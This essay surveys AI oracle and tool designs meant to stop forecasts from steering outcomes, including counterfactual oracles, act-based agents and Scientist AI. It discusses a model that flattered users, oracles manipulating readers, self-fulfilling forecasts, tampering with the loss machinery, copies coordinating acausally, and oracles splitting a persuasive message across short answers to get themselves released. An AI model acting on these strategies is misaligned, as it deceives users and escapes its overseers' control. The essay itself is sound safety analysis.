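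OpenAI's statements are clearer about why it released the update. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. But a small group of users had tried the new version in a live comparison and seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it. User reactions therefore influenced the update twice, through the reward in training and through the decision to release it.

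Neither statement covers whether the flattery changed what users believed or later wanted, so it isn't clear that the model influenced them the way a forecast causes a bank run. The model may only have exploited people's tendency to rate agreeable answers highly.

As part of its response, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But if training rewards the model for how satisfied users are weeks later, it also rewards any lasting change in the users that makes them easier to satisfy.

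## Tool AI and act-based agents

A developer who doesn't want training to reward a system for its effects on people could build one that only calculates and displays answers. Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for such a system, which he called a tool, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of AGI. The institute expected an AGI to maximise some measure of value and hoped to find a measure that was safe to maximise. Karnofsky doubted that even the best team could find one, and he thought the institute had neglected tools, which he considered safer.

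### Karnofsky's case for tools

Karnofsky's example of a tool AI is Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. The program has no overall quantity to maximise, so Karnofsky sees no reason for it to trick the driver.

Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating the action A that would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. An agent then carries out A, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions score well. He says that programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, so they can choose what the second step does.

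The tool searches over actions the user could take, not over ways to word the summary. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, explains why this matters using the example of a tool asked for ways to produce paperclips. If it searches for a plan, it can return one that sounds so bad that nobody will follow it, because the plan still scores well. If it searches for the sentence that would lead to the most paperclips once the user hears it, it will choose something persuasive.

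Karnofsky's tool also takes D as fixed. It can recommend collecting more data and explain why, but people decide whether to do so. It therefore never calculates how its own report would change the data.

This protects against steering but not against bad effects. Gwern Branwen (2016) points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that route planners exist so that drivers will follow them, and that traffic changes when enough drivers do. Advice that is right for each driver can slow everyone down, an effect called Braess's paradox.

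In the standard example, 4,000 drivers split evenly between two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every hundred drivers on it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. Every trip therefore takes 65 minutes. The city then opens a very short link that lets drivers use both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. The planner correctly calculates that a single driver who switched to this new route would take about 40 minutes. Once all 4,000 drivers follow the advice to switch, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80.

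Fresh data would not correct the planner's advice. A driver who went back to a wide road would now need 85 minutes, so taking the link is still best for each driver. The advice is therefore stable, even though every driver loses 15 minutes and the planner gains nothing from the delay.

### Why displaying the answer is harder than it looks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied to Karnofsky the same year. According to Grace's summary, he thought a harmless tool would be hard to specify formally. His main concern was Karnofsky's second step. When a chess program recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a search through billions of positions, which no player could read, so a tool has to select what to tell the user. If it selects the summary it predicts will bring the user's beliefs closest to the facts, it is choosing words for their effect on a person.

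Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient, as the tool predicted, chooses to die sooner. This gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the developer scores the tool on whether users end up with accurate beliefs, this answer scores well because it comes true. Scoring the tool on how good the outcome is creates a different problem, since a false statement can score well if it leads the user to act in the right way.

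The argument applies to a tool that chooses its reports based on their predicted effects. A route map has a fixed format, so Google Maps doesn't need to predict how a driver will react to it. Karnofsky gave a similar answer, saying that developers have often built interfaces that make software understandable to people who couldn't follow its calculations.

Fixed formats work well for maps because designers know what drivers want to know, but a general adviser would have to decide which of a plan's many effects to mention. In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines asking for a way to prevent human suffering and getting two plans, one to cure all diseases and one to kill everybody. The user can reject the second plan if the summary describes it plainly. Branwen reports Armstrong's concern that a summary might leave out the drawback that matters most to people, or present the plan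 in the most attractive way.

Nick Bostrom worried more about the first step. According to Branwen, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that a capable enough search will produce creative and dangerous plans, even if nobody designed the software to have goals. Bostrom also warns that a question-answering system might manipulate users into asking easy questions, or make the world simpler and so easier to predict. Reading notes on *Superintelligence* quote him suggesting that an explicitly agent-like design can make a system more predictable and transparent.

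Grace questions whether a powerful tool has to search for plans. The tool could instead describe the main consequences of a plan the user already has. It would select its outputs for their accuracy as descriptions, and might not compare alternatives. This would avoid Bostrom's objection, but the user would have to think of the plan.

Branwen objects that people won't stay satisfied with tools. If human approval takes half the time of a trading decision, removing every other delay can at most double the speed, so firms have a reason to remove the human. People also check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. Branwen says that by about 2007, human mistakes were increasingly deciding chess games played by teams of people and programs. In terms of the response function R, more trust makes outcomes depend more strongly on the answer while users check it less for errors.

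Branwen adds that systems which act can learn better because they can choose their own data. An adaptive medical trial, for example, can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial needs. This matters particularly for decision-dependent labels, since the surest way to measure a forecast's effect is to vary the forecast. A tool that takes D as fixed may never learn how people respond to it. Branwen mentions that YouTube switched from predicting the next video to using REINFORCE, a policy gradient method. The older system fitted records of what people watched, whereas the newer one can make a recommendation more often because of what viewers did after seeing it.

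### Agents that act on short-term preferences

Paul Christiano (2015), in *Act-based agents*, proposes systems that do act, but whose goals extend only to what the user wants from the present action. He describes three kinds:

- An approval-directed agent takes the action the user would most approve of.
- An imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take.
- A narrow value learner takes the action the user would prefer it to take.

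A chess player can have preferences about the next move, keeping a bishop, winning the game and the respect that winning brings. An act-based agent would follow the player's preferences about the next move. Christiano admits that it isn't clear exactly what makes a preference narrow enough.

He expects these agents to tolerate mistakes in their own understanding of the user. Even a system with a vague understanding of people should realise that a user wouldn't approve of being killed. If its model of the user is roughly right, it will also ask the user what to do and avoid manipulation, so people can correct the remaining errors.

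Yudkowsky objected that a system might learn the wrong general rule from human judgements. It might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises some quantity, and then kill them because its version of that quantity would be higher if they died. Christiano replied that this would be an obviously bad prediction about what people approve of, and that a capable predictor should at least be uncertain about it.

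Ryan Carey agreed with Christiano only about the sort of actions that people normally take. A system that searches all possible actions for the highest predicted approval may find one for which the prediction is badly wrong. Armstrong's oracle simulation showed the same risk on a small scale when a finer search found the flaw he had planted.

Christiano later clarified that he means short-term preferences on reflection, or what the user would want the system to do next if the user had thought about it for a long time. In chess, this corresponds to the move a player would choose after a long analysis rather than the one they like at first glance. On reflection, a sensible player would rank moves by the true chance of winning after each one.

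The clarification means that an act-based agent can take distant consequences into account. Suppose a central bank official asks the agent to draft a statement about a sound bank. On reflection, the official would not want a statement that started a run, so the agent shouldn't write one, even if the run would make the statement true. This consideration doesn't constrain a predictor that ignores its own influence. But nobody can record what the official would think after unlimited reflection. The available label is a rating the official gives today, perhaps after reading the agent's own arguments.

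### Why the diagram is the same, and when it stops being the same

Everitt and colleagues give act-based agents the same causal diagram as supervised learning. They state the equivalence in a sentence, but working through an example shows what it requires. Suppose the official has a settled opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10, of three ways to respond to rumours about the bank:

| Action | Official's rating |
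|---|---|
| Publish the bank's accounts | 8 |
| Say nothing | 5 |
| Announce an investigation | 2 |

The situation at the bank is the question, and the agent's action is the answer. The whole column of ratings is the state, which serves as the label. The agent's action determines which rating becomes its reward but doesn't change the ratings, so there is an arrow from the answer to the reward but none from the answer to the state. For an imitation learner, the state is instead the action the official would order, and the reward depends on whether the agent's action matches it.

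The diagram changes if the official gives the rating a week later, after seeing what happened. "Say nothing" might then get a 9 if the rumours die down and a 1 if depositors panic. The action now affects the rating through what happens at the bank, so the agent has an incentive to control those events, or at least what the official sees of them. An action with good visible results would get a high rating even if it also caused harm the official doesn't see. Asking for the rating before the agent acts removes this path, but the official must then judge the action without seeing its results.

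Explanations can also change the ratings. Suppose the agent argues so well for an investigation that the official's rating rises from 2 to 9. One could keep the original diagram by listing every possible explanation in the table, with the rating the official would give after reading it. This longer table is fixed before the agent acts, so the arrow from answer to state disappears again, but the agent still scores best by finding the most persuasive explanation. The missing arrow therefore gives little assurance against such persuasion unless the state represents a judgement that the agent's words can't change. A developer could get closer to such a judgement by asking someone who hasn't read the explanation to rate the action.

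Finally, if the developers keep collecting ratings from deployed use, they will eventually train on ratings that earlier versions of the agent helped shape. This could also happen to the click model described earlier, and it happened with the gambling advice in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

### Does a trained system keep ignoring its influence?

For both tools and act-based agents, Everitt and colleagues rely on the claim that a system trained on independent labels keeps acting as if its answers didn't affect the labels after deployment. Part of this claim is certainly right. If the developers freeze the system's parameters, nothing that happens after deployment can train it to exploit its influence on the labels. Its behavior then depends on the rule it learned beforehand.

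In an essay on oracles trained on historical data, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein object that such data don't determine which rule the system learns. The training set contains no case in which the system's own prediction affected the outcome, so the training loss would be the same whether the system learned to predict what will actually happen or what would happen if it made no prediction.

The bank-run example shows the difference. Take again the version in which 90% of the banks fail after a published forecast of 50% or more and 30% fail otherwise, including when nobody publishes a forecast. Three rules that a system might have learned give these forecasts:

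| Rule | Banks in the training data | Banks after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast | 30% | 30% |
| Publish any forecast that will be accurate once published | 30% | 30% or 90% |
| Publish the forecast with the lowest expected squared error | 30% | 90% |

Every rule has an expected squared error of 0.21 on the training data. Adding more historical banks can't distinguish the rules, because they all make the same predictions for those banks.

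Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle consequence-blind if it chooses its predictions without considering what they will cause. They regard consequence-blindness as the ideal for safety, but think it is unlikely to arise by default and that nobody yet knows how to make training favour it.

Whether the objection applies depends on what the system can represent. A logistic regression that predicts bank failures from balance sheets gives the same output for the same balance sheet before and after deployment. It cannot predict how depositors will react to its forecasts, so the "as if" claim holds for it. A language model trained on accounts of past bank runs could have learned that trusted forecasts cause them, even though none of those forecasts was its own.

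People who discussed Karnofsky's proposal disagreed about how likely such a system would be to use that knowledge. One side argued that steering would need a special design, in which the system predicts what would follow from each possible output and compares the results. They added that a developer with a predictor good enough to do this could use it without the extra machinery. The other side replied that a general predictor learns about many influences on the future, such as interest rates, and would take its own outputs into account in the same way, without special instruction.

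Hudson and Treutlein offer a related argument for honesty. Suppose that announcing an 80% chance of some event makes its chance 80%, and that announcing 30% makes it 30%. A system that maximises its expected score would announce 80%, because that makes the outcome more predictable. A system that simply reports its estimates would not favour either number. Both systems need to estimate probabilities, but the score maximiser must also compute which report scores best. With a proper scoring rule, this extra step does not improve the score during training on historical data, so training may favour the simpler system.

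That is a reason to expect less steering, though Hudson and Treutlein present no experiment testing it. The honest system must still answer either 80% or 30%, and the argument doesn't determine which.

### Three ways in which oracles can differ

Hudson and Treutlein divide the possible behaviours along three axes, each of which covers part of what it takes to be consequence-blind.

An oracle can be factual, meaning that it predicts the actual world, or counterfactual, meaning that it predicts a world in which its prediction has no influence. A counterfactual oracle could still choose its answers for their effect on the actual world. Hudson and Treutlein compare it to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight, and who may choose an answer to impress their friends even though the question is about a fictional world. Similarly, an oracle could predict a world without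 its forecast but word its answer to influence real depositors.

The choice of imaginary world also matters. If the oracle predicts what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist, people there might build another oracle and ask it the same question. A world where nobody can build one may be so different from ours that the predictions are of little use. Hudson and Treutlein suggest instead having the oracle predict how people would respond if a much simpler system with fixed probabilities gave the answer. This keeps the imaginary world close to ours without requiring a search for a self-fulfilling forecast.

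We can build any of these in two ways. The oracle can know that people read its answers but aim to predict the imaginary world, or it can be unaware that anyone reads them. The first seems much easier to train, for example by scoring the oracle only on answers nobody has read. Hudson and Treutlein consider real unawareness safer, but removing a fact from a model is hard. The model might infer its own existence from something as simple as knowing that machines can make predictions.

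The second axis is myopia. A myopic oracle chooses each prediction only for how well that prediction will score, while a non-myopic one also considers its effect on other predictions. An oracle that maximises its total number of correct answers would benefit from a steady stream of easy questions, and one that minimises its total error would benefit if people stopped asking questions. Either might give a worse answer now to bring about the outcome it benefits from. Training on historical data can't reveal whether an oracle is myopic, because the oracle's answers don't affect which question comes next in the data set.

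Hudson and Treutlein think that myopia is probably necessary for safety and may arise by default, but they don't know how to check for it or make it more likely. A myopic oracle can still steer the outcome of the question it is answering, which is enough to cause a bank run.

However, they think the harm from this might be limited, because a self-fulfilling prediction must still come true after people react to it. If an oracle predicts that someone will take a job and regret it, the person will probably turn the job down, and the prediction will be wrong. Predictions that come true therefore tend to look acceptable to those who read them. But this protection fails when each person gains by joining in. In a falling market, selling makes sense for each investor who believes the forecast, even though everyone would be better off if nobody sold. Depositors in a bank run are in the same position.

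An oracle may also get a chance to affect an event after predicting it. If its objective depends on how its earlier forecast turns out, it has an incentive to make the forecast come true. It has no such incentive if its objective is only expected accuracy at the moment of forecasting. Oracles with either objective again behave identically on historical questions, because they can't affect events that have already happened.

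The third axis is decision theory, the rules an agent uses to connect its choices to outcomes. A causal oracle selects an answer based only on what that answer causes, while an acausal oracle also takes into account what its answer reveals about the answers of similar systems, such as copies of itself.

Suppose a thousand copies of a model each forecast the fate of a different bank. A single forecast of failure barely affects depositors, so the bank still fails 30% of the time. If all the copies forecast failure, a panic follows and 95% of the banks fail. A copy that reasons causally and scores 1 for a correct answer says "will survive" and expects to score 0.7. A copy that reasons acausally may assume that the others will answer as it does, and so expect to score 0.95 if it says "will fail". Each copy may care only about its own question, but their answers together cause a panic, which is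 why Hudson and Treutlein warn that acausal reasoning can cancel the benefits of myopia.

One hope is that training produces causal oracles by default, since the outcomes of historical questions don't depend on what any copy of the oracle answers. But a capable acausal oracle would behave like a causal one on those questions, so good training results wouldn't rule out an acausal oracle.

### Self-fulfilling answers without self-awareness

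Even a predictor with no model of itself could produce self-fulfilling answers if it modeled some other forecaster as usually right.

Suppose predictor A's model of the world doesn't include A itself, but does include a trusted predictor B whose forecasts almost always come true. Someone asks A what will happen to a bank. A writes a story about the coming month and revises it until every part is plausible. In the story, the governor of the central bank asks B for a forecast, and depositors hear the result. If B forecasts a 60% risk, depositors panic and the risk becomes 90%. That makes B wrong, which is implausible, so A changes B's forecast to 90%, and the story is then consistent. A would also accept a story in which B forecasts 30% and the risk stays at 30%.

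A has therefore searched for a fixed point without considering its own influence. If depositors then treat A's answer as they would have treated B's, the story comes true. The argument depends on how A makes predictions, and revising a story back and forth doesn't always make it consistent. But consistent stories are among the most plausible, so a thorough search for plausible stories will tend to find them. A system that keeps a million draft stories and drops the implausible ones could also find a consistent story, because it would drop those in which B turns out to be wrong.

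Repeated use can have a similar effect even when the system is frozen, because its past answers can influence its later ones. Suppose the system reads the news before each answer, and the news includes its last forecast. It can then predict how depositors will respond to that forecast and publish a corrected one, which depositors will read before the system answers again. In the example with R(p) = 0.2 + 0.2p, its answers approach the fixed point as they do under retraining, but its parameters never change.

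One precaution is to ask what will happen if people ignore the system's forecasts and those of every other trusted predictor. This removes the feedback loop from the question, although the system might not interpret the condition as intended.

### Forecasters trained on the past and Scientist AI

Turtel and colleagues trained their forecaster on news events that had already ended, which makes it close to the historical oracle that Hudson and Treutlein discuss. A forecast can't change an event that is already over, so the influence term in the full gradient is zero. Training therefore can't reward steering, whatever the method, even if the developer uses the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. Choosing between versions by their scores on old questions doesn't reward steering either, but choosing by their results in live use could.

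The training does not prepare such a forecaster for readers who act on its answers. Its source articles may describe forecasts by rating agencies, pollsters or markets and what people did in response, so it could learn how influential forecasts work. Historical data leave open whether it would apply this to its own answers. A direct test would be to ask the model the same question with different statements about who will read the answer, and see whether the forecast changes. A change wouldn't prove that the model was steering the outcome, since an honest forecaster should also respond to an audience that can affect the event. A shift towards more predictable outcomes that reduced accuracy would be better evidence of steering.

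*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a more ambitious question-answering system called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with explicit estimates of uncertainty. The system is meant to explain the world without acting in it, and to have no lasting goals or built-in awareness of its own situation.

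Without lasting goals, Scientist AI would have no reason to give a worse answer now to get easier questions later. Its lack of situational awareness is a weaker safeguard, because the example of predictors A and B involves no self-awareness. If the system's theories describe a world with trusted forecasters, a question about that world's future can still have several self-consistent answers.

The most direct remedy is to state in the question what people will have read. For the banks in the table of learned rules, the correct answers are:

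| Question | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Will the bank fail if nobody reads a forecast? | 30% |
| Will it fail if depositors read a forecast of 30%? | 30% |
| Will it fail if depositors read a forecast of 60%? | 90% |
| Will it fail if depositors read a forecast of 90%? | 90% |

Each question has one correct answer, unlike "Will the bank fail?", where the answer depends on what depositors read. The system therefore has no fixed points to choose between. Someone still has to decide what to publish, but can now see the consequences of each choice.

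Labels for such questions are hard to get. Historical records contain few cases of depositors reading a forecast from a trusted AI system, and none that show how they would have reacted to a different forecast about the same bank at the same time. The answers would therefore rest on the system's theories about how people react. The first question in the table is the easiest to check, because developers can keep a forecast from everyone until the outcome is known.

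## Training only on answers nobody has read

Developers can find out whether a bank fails when nobody reads a forecast by keeping some forecasts secret. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, built a design on this called the counterfactual oracle. It handles each question in four steps:

1. The system gives an answer, and nobody sees it yet.
2. A random draw decides whether people may read it.
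3. If they may, the developers end the episode with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer.
4. Otherwise the answer stays hidden. An automated program waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call the last case an erasure. As a worst case, they assume that the system is arbitrarily intelligent and that some answer would persuade people to release it. The answer's persuasiveness can't increase the system's reward, because if people read the answer, the episode has already ended with a reward of 0, and if it stays hidden, it can't persuade anyone.

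Let E stand for an erasure, and let I<sub>E</sub> be 1 if one happens and 0 otherwise. If F is the quantity in question, o the answer and S a proper scoring rule, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[I_E\,S(F,o)\big]=P(E)\;\mathbb{E}\big[S(F,o)\mid E\big]$$

The probability of an erasure doesn't depend on the answer, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. When an erasure happens, F can't depend on the answer either, as a proper scoring rule requires. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. If the question is whether a bank will fail, the best answer is the probability that it fails given that nobody reads the forecast.

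### Separating influence from reward

In *Understanding Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues use a separate causal diagram for each outcome of the draw. When people read the answer, an arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, but none enters the reward, which is always 0. When the answer is hidden, the state and the answer both affect the reward, but the answer no longer affects the state. Neither diagram has a path from the answer through the state to the reward, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on the state in either case.

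A single diagram with the draw as a node would be misleading. It would have to include both the arrow from answer to state and the arrow from state to reward, since each is active some of the time. Under the graphical test, the two arrows would then form a complete path, even though they are never active together.

In their comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues avoid this with a twin network, a diagram that shows the actual world beside an imaginary one. Depositors in the actual world read the answer and may react to it, but nobody in the imaginary world reads it. The reward compares the answer with the state of the imaginary world, so real depositors' reactions to the answer can't change the reward. The twin network represents what the system should optimise, and the random draw is a way to train the system to optimise it.

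### A form of supervised learning

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) describes the design in more familiar terms. The developers train on each hidden answer with an ordinary supervised loss and keep the system from influencing the label. They continue training during deployment, on randomly selected questions. Dai quotes Paul Christiano on why the random selection should happen after the system has answered. If the system can't predict the selection, the questions it trains on can't differ noticeably from the ones people rely on.

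This is an advantage over historical data. In the bank-run example where a published forecast of 50% or more causes a panic, historical training couldn't distinguish a system that ignores its readers from one that would forecast 90% once it had some. Hidden answers can:

| Forecast when the system expects readers | Failure rate if the forecast stays hidden | Expected squared error on hidden answers |
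|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 30% | 0.57 |

A system that forecasts 90% because it predicts a panic has a much higher loss whenever the panic doesn't happen. Hudson and Treutlein make the same comparison in general terms. On a hidden question, the system makes a prediction that would usually have influenced the world, which it never does on a historical question.

Training on hidden answers still can't fully determine what the system learns. In the discussion of Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the loss, and a system could lower the loss by tampering with that machine. Dai concluded that until an opportunity to tamper arises, training can't distinguish a system that would take it from one that wouldn't. Even a system whose only goal is to reduce the true distance between answer and label might do so by changing the label, if it found a way. Dai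 had at first thought that supervised training on independent labels ruled out such behavior, but he later added a note that he had changed his mind.

The design also protects each question only from the influence of its own answer. A forecast that people read today could calm depositors and make next month's hidden questions easier. Ordinary gradient descent does not directly reinforce such a forecast for this effect, but population-based training could, even if it ranked learners only on hidden answers. Developers would lose the protection more directly if they chose between versions by their accuracy on answers people had read.

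### The price of a label

If the developers hide one answer in 100, 10,000 questions produce only 100 labels. For a group of similar banks that fail 15% of the time, an estimate from 100 labels has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 0.36 points from all 10,000. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof requires only some chance of an erasure, because it concerns a system that already knows how to forecast. A system that still has to learn needs enough actual erasures to learn from, and has to wait for the outcome each time.

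Users also go without the hidden answers. A similar problem arises in medicine, where a risk score that guides treatment distorts the records needed to update it. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose giving no score to a random group of patients and retraining on that group. Their main example is a score that helps doctors decide who should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Women in the holdout group would receive the best care available without a score.

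A larger holdout group makes the next score more accurate but leaves more patients without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the total cost for a population of N people does not have to grow faster than N<sup>2/3</sup>. If it grows at this rate, a population a thousand times larger has a hundred times the total cost, or a tenth of the cost per person. Holdout groups are therefore easiest to justify for widely used systems.

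People are least willing to leave an answer unread when they most want to know it. A central bank that asks whether a major bank is about to collapse won't readily leave the answer unread. If the developers never hide answers to such questions, the system gets no labels for them. If the system can also recognise these questions, its answers to them never affect its reward.

One remedy is to hide important answers less often and give each hidden one more weight. If the developers hide one in 100 routine answers and one in 1,000 important ones, they can multiply the loss on the important ones by ten. This restores the balance between the two kinds of question, but 1,000 important questions still produce only one label on average. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also answer the ethical objection, arguing that a holdout confines the harm to the people in it, whereas the alternatives make the score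 less accurate for everyone.

For some questions, hiding the answer also removes the label. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. If doctors would try the treatment only after reading a favourable answer, hiding the answer leaves no result to compare it with. So whenever the answer is hidden, someone has to test the treatment anyway.

### Asking again, and asking someone else

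Hiding an answer also tempts people to ask again, because they still want to know it. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid repeating a question after an erasure, because the system could anticipate the second answer and predict a world in which people had read it. Hudson and Treutlein expect operators to ask again anyway, perhaps by rephrasing the question or splitting it into parts.

Suppose banks of a certain type fail 15% of the time if nobody reads a forecast, and at a rate of R(p) = 0.2 + 0.2p if people read the forecast p. Reading even a forecast of zero raises the failure rate to 20%, perhaps because depositors worry when they see that someone asked. A system trained on answers that stay hidden forecasts 0.15. If operators always ask the question again and read the second answer, the labels follow R, and training leads to the fixed point of 0.25. If they do this half the time, training leads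 to about 0.19.

The developers could prevent some of this by making one draw for a whole topic. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions to share an erasure, with the reward equal to the sum of their scores. Then an operator who couldn't see the forecast for the bank couldn't see the one for its share price either. The developers would still have to recognise which questions are related.

An operator has less control over other people's systems than over its own. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which its own answer is hidden but the other's is public. Two bank forecasters trained this way would also converge to a fixed point, 0.25. If one publishes 0.15, the other's hidden answers are scored against a failure rate of 23%, so it learns to forecast 0.23. The first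 then moves to about 0.246, and both continue toward 0.25.

In the bank-run example, the result could be much worse. If both oracles forecast a 90% chance of failure, hiding one forecast doesn't stop the panic, because depositors still read the other. The bank fails 90% of the time, so the hidden forecast scores well. Neither oracle can improve its score by changing only its own forecast, although 70% of these banks would survive if both forecasts were hidden.

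A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that the owners could avoid this by sharing one random draw. If each system hides one answer in 100, separate draws would hide both answers about once in 10,000 questions, while a shared draw would hide both about 100 times. But competing companies would have to agree to share the draw and recognise when their users were asking the same thing. They also couldn't hide prediction markets or human forecasters. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that avoiding these fixed points requires predicting a world in which oracles can't exist, and nobody knows how to train a system to do that.

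### The wrong world, or the right baseline

Even if every safeguard works, the answer describes what would happen if nobody read it. In the example with R(p) = 0.2 + 0.2p, the system publishes 0.15, and the bank's probability of failure is then 23%. Training can't correct this eight-point error, because the developers never score an answer that people have read.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the gap with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When the prediction was hidden, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people read it, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on predictions that people read. For example, if a company would have made 6 and people read a prediction of 6, it made 7.8. A prediction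 of 10.5 would have come true.

The experiment illustrates what the answers mean, but it doesn't test whether erasure prevents manipulation, because a network this simple could not plan around its readers. Nobody appears to have published a test of the procedure on a language model in 2025 or 2026, and the closest recent work is theoretical.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers the gap a basic flaw. The answer is based on the assumption that nobody reads it, which anyone who has read it knows is false. If the outcome depends on what that person now believes, the answer only describes what would have happened if nobody had read it.

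Sometimes, though, people need to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk of a blood clot is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat patients in proportion to their scores, a self-consistent score might settle at 30%, which prompts milder treatment than the patient needs. A doctor deciding whether to treat should see the 50% risk. Holtman similarly notes that people who ask about future dangers want the predictions to prove false, because they are asking so they can prevent the dangers.

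The objection is stronger when the reaction affects the readers themselves. A depositor who reads 15% and doesn't know that the figure assumes nobody will read it will underestimate the danger. Correcting the figure to 23% would only start the regress that worried Morgenstern.

Heitzig proposes reporting a range instead. The system starts from the probability of failure if it gives no answer, works out what the probability would become if it published that number, then if it published the result, and so on. If higher forecasts never lower the probability and the reaction to a range always falls within the reactions to the numbers in it, the answer is the interval from the starting point to the fixed point this process reaches. In the bank example, the sequence begins 0.15, 0.23, 0.246, and the system would report "15% to 25%".

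The rule stops the system from choosing between several fixed points, which is Heitzig's main aim. The starting point then determines which fixed point the range includes. In the newspaper example with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, a starting point of 50% gives a range of 10% to 50%, even though a forecast of 90% would also come true. Heitzig's wider alternative includes every self-consistent forecast. Both versions require an estimate of how people would react to forecasts the system has never published, and Heitzig leaves open how to make that estimate.

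*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a newer version of the Scientist AI proposal, avoids live scoring. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) train the system on a fixed dataset and choose between versions of it using only measures calculated from that dataset. The system can still predict what would happen if people read a particular forecast. If several forecasts would each come true when read, separate code chooses between them by rules that people can inspect.

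This approach doesn't require hiding any answers, but it also gives up the labels that could have exposed a system that forecasts 90% on the assumption that a panic will follow. Bengio and colleagues argue instead that dangerous systems are rare among those training could produce, and that training without feedback from consequences doesn't directly select for them. They prove a bound on the probability of getting one, but the bound depends on assumptions about training that they haven't tested. They also allow a later training run to use outcomes observed after deployment, so one version's answers could still affect the next version's labels.

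### Short answers and imaginary erasures

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the system to a short list of answers the developers consider safe. A system that can say only "yes" or "no" has little chance of persuading anyone to release it. The developers can score every answer, so 10,000 questions produce 10,000 labels.

Those labels can still depend on the answers. In the bank-run example, one word is enough to start the run, and a low-bandwidth oracle that maximises its expected score would say "will fail". Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which the best answer stays the same whether or not the system gives one. The bank question does not meet this condition, because the best answer would be "will survive" if the system said nothing.

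The low-bandwidth design can handle some requests for advice that a counterfactual oracle can't. To choose a research project, the developers could fund the one the system recommends and another chosen at random, then reward the system for how much better its choice turned out than the random one. The reward must cover only the current answer. Otherwise the system could spread a dangerous message over several answers that each look safe.

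Several oracles could do the same together. Suppose the developers consider any message of up to five bits safe. That is enough to pick out one of 32 answers, but the question has 1,024 possible answers. The developers might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't check the first half before they read the second, each oracle could supply half of a message that persuades people to release both oracles.

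Holtman keeps the counterfactual question but moves the erasures into the system's planning. The system learns a model of how the world responds to what appears on its screen. It then changes the model so that people always see a blank screen, finds the answer that would be most accurate in that imaginary world, and displays it in the real one. People read every answer, so nobody has to give up a forecast about a major bank. But if the people in the imaginary world routinely consult another oracle when the screen is blank, the difficulty with multiple oracles returns.

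The system also has to predict how people would react to a blank screen, without ever having observed such reactions. Holtman interprets Armstrong and O'Rourke's real erasures as experiments that supply this information. Without them, the system could use occasions when people had read an answer to an unrelated question, because that answer told them as little about the bank as a blank screen would.

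A system trained only on published forecasts about the bank could make wrong predictions even with unlimited data. It could learn that R(p) = 0.2 + 0.2p, treat a blank screen as a forecast of zero, and predict a failure rate of 20%. The true rate when nobody reads a forecast is 15%, and a few real erasures would reveal the difference.
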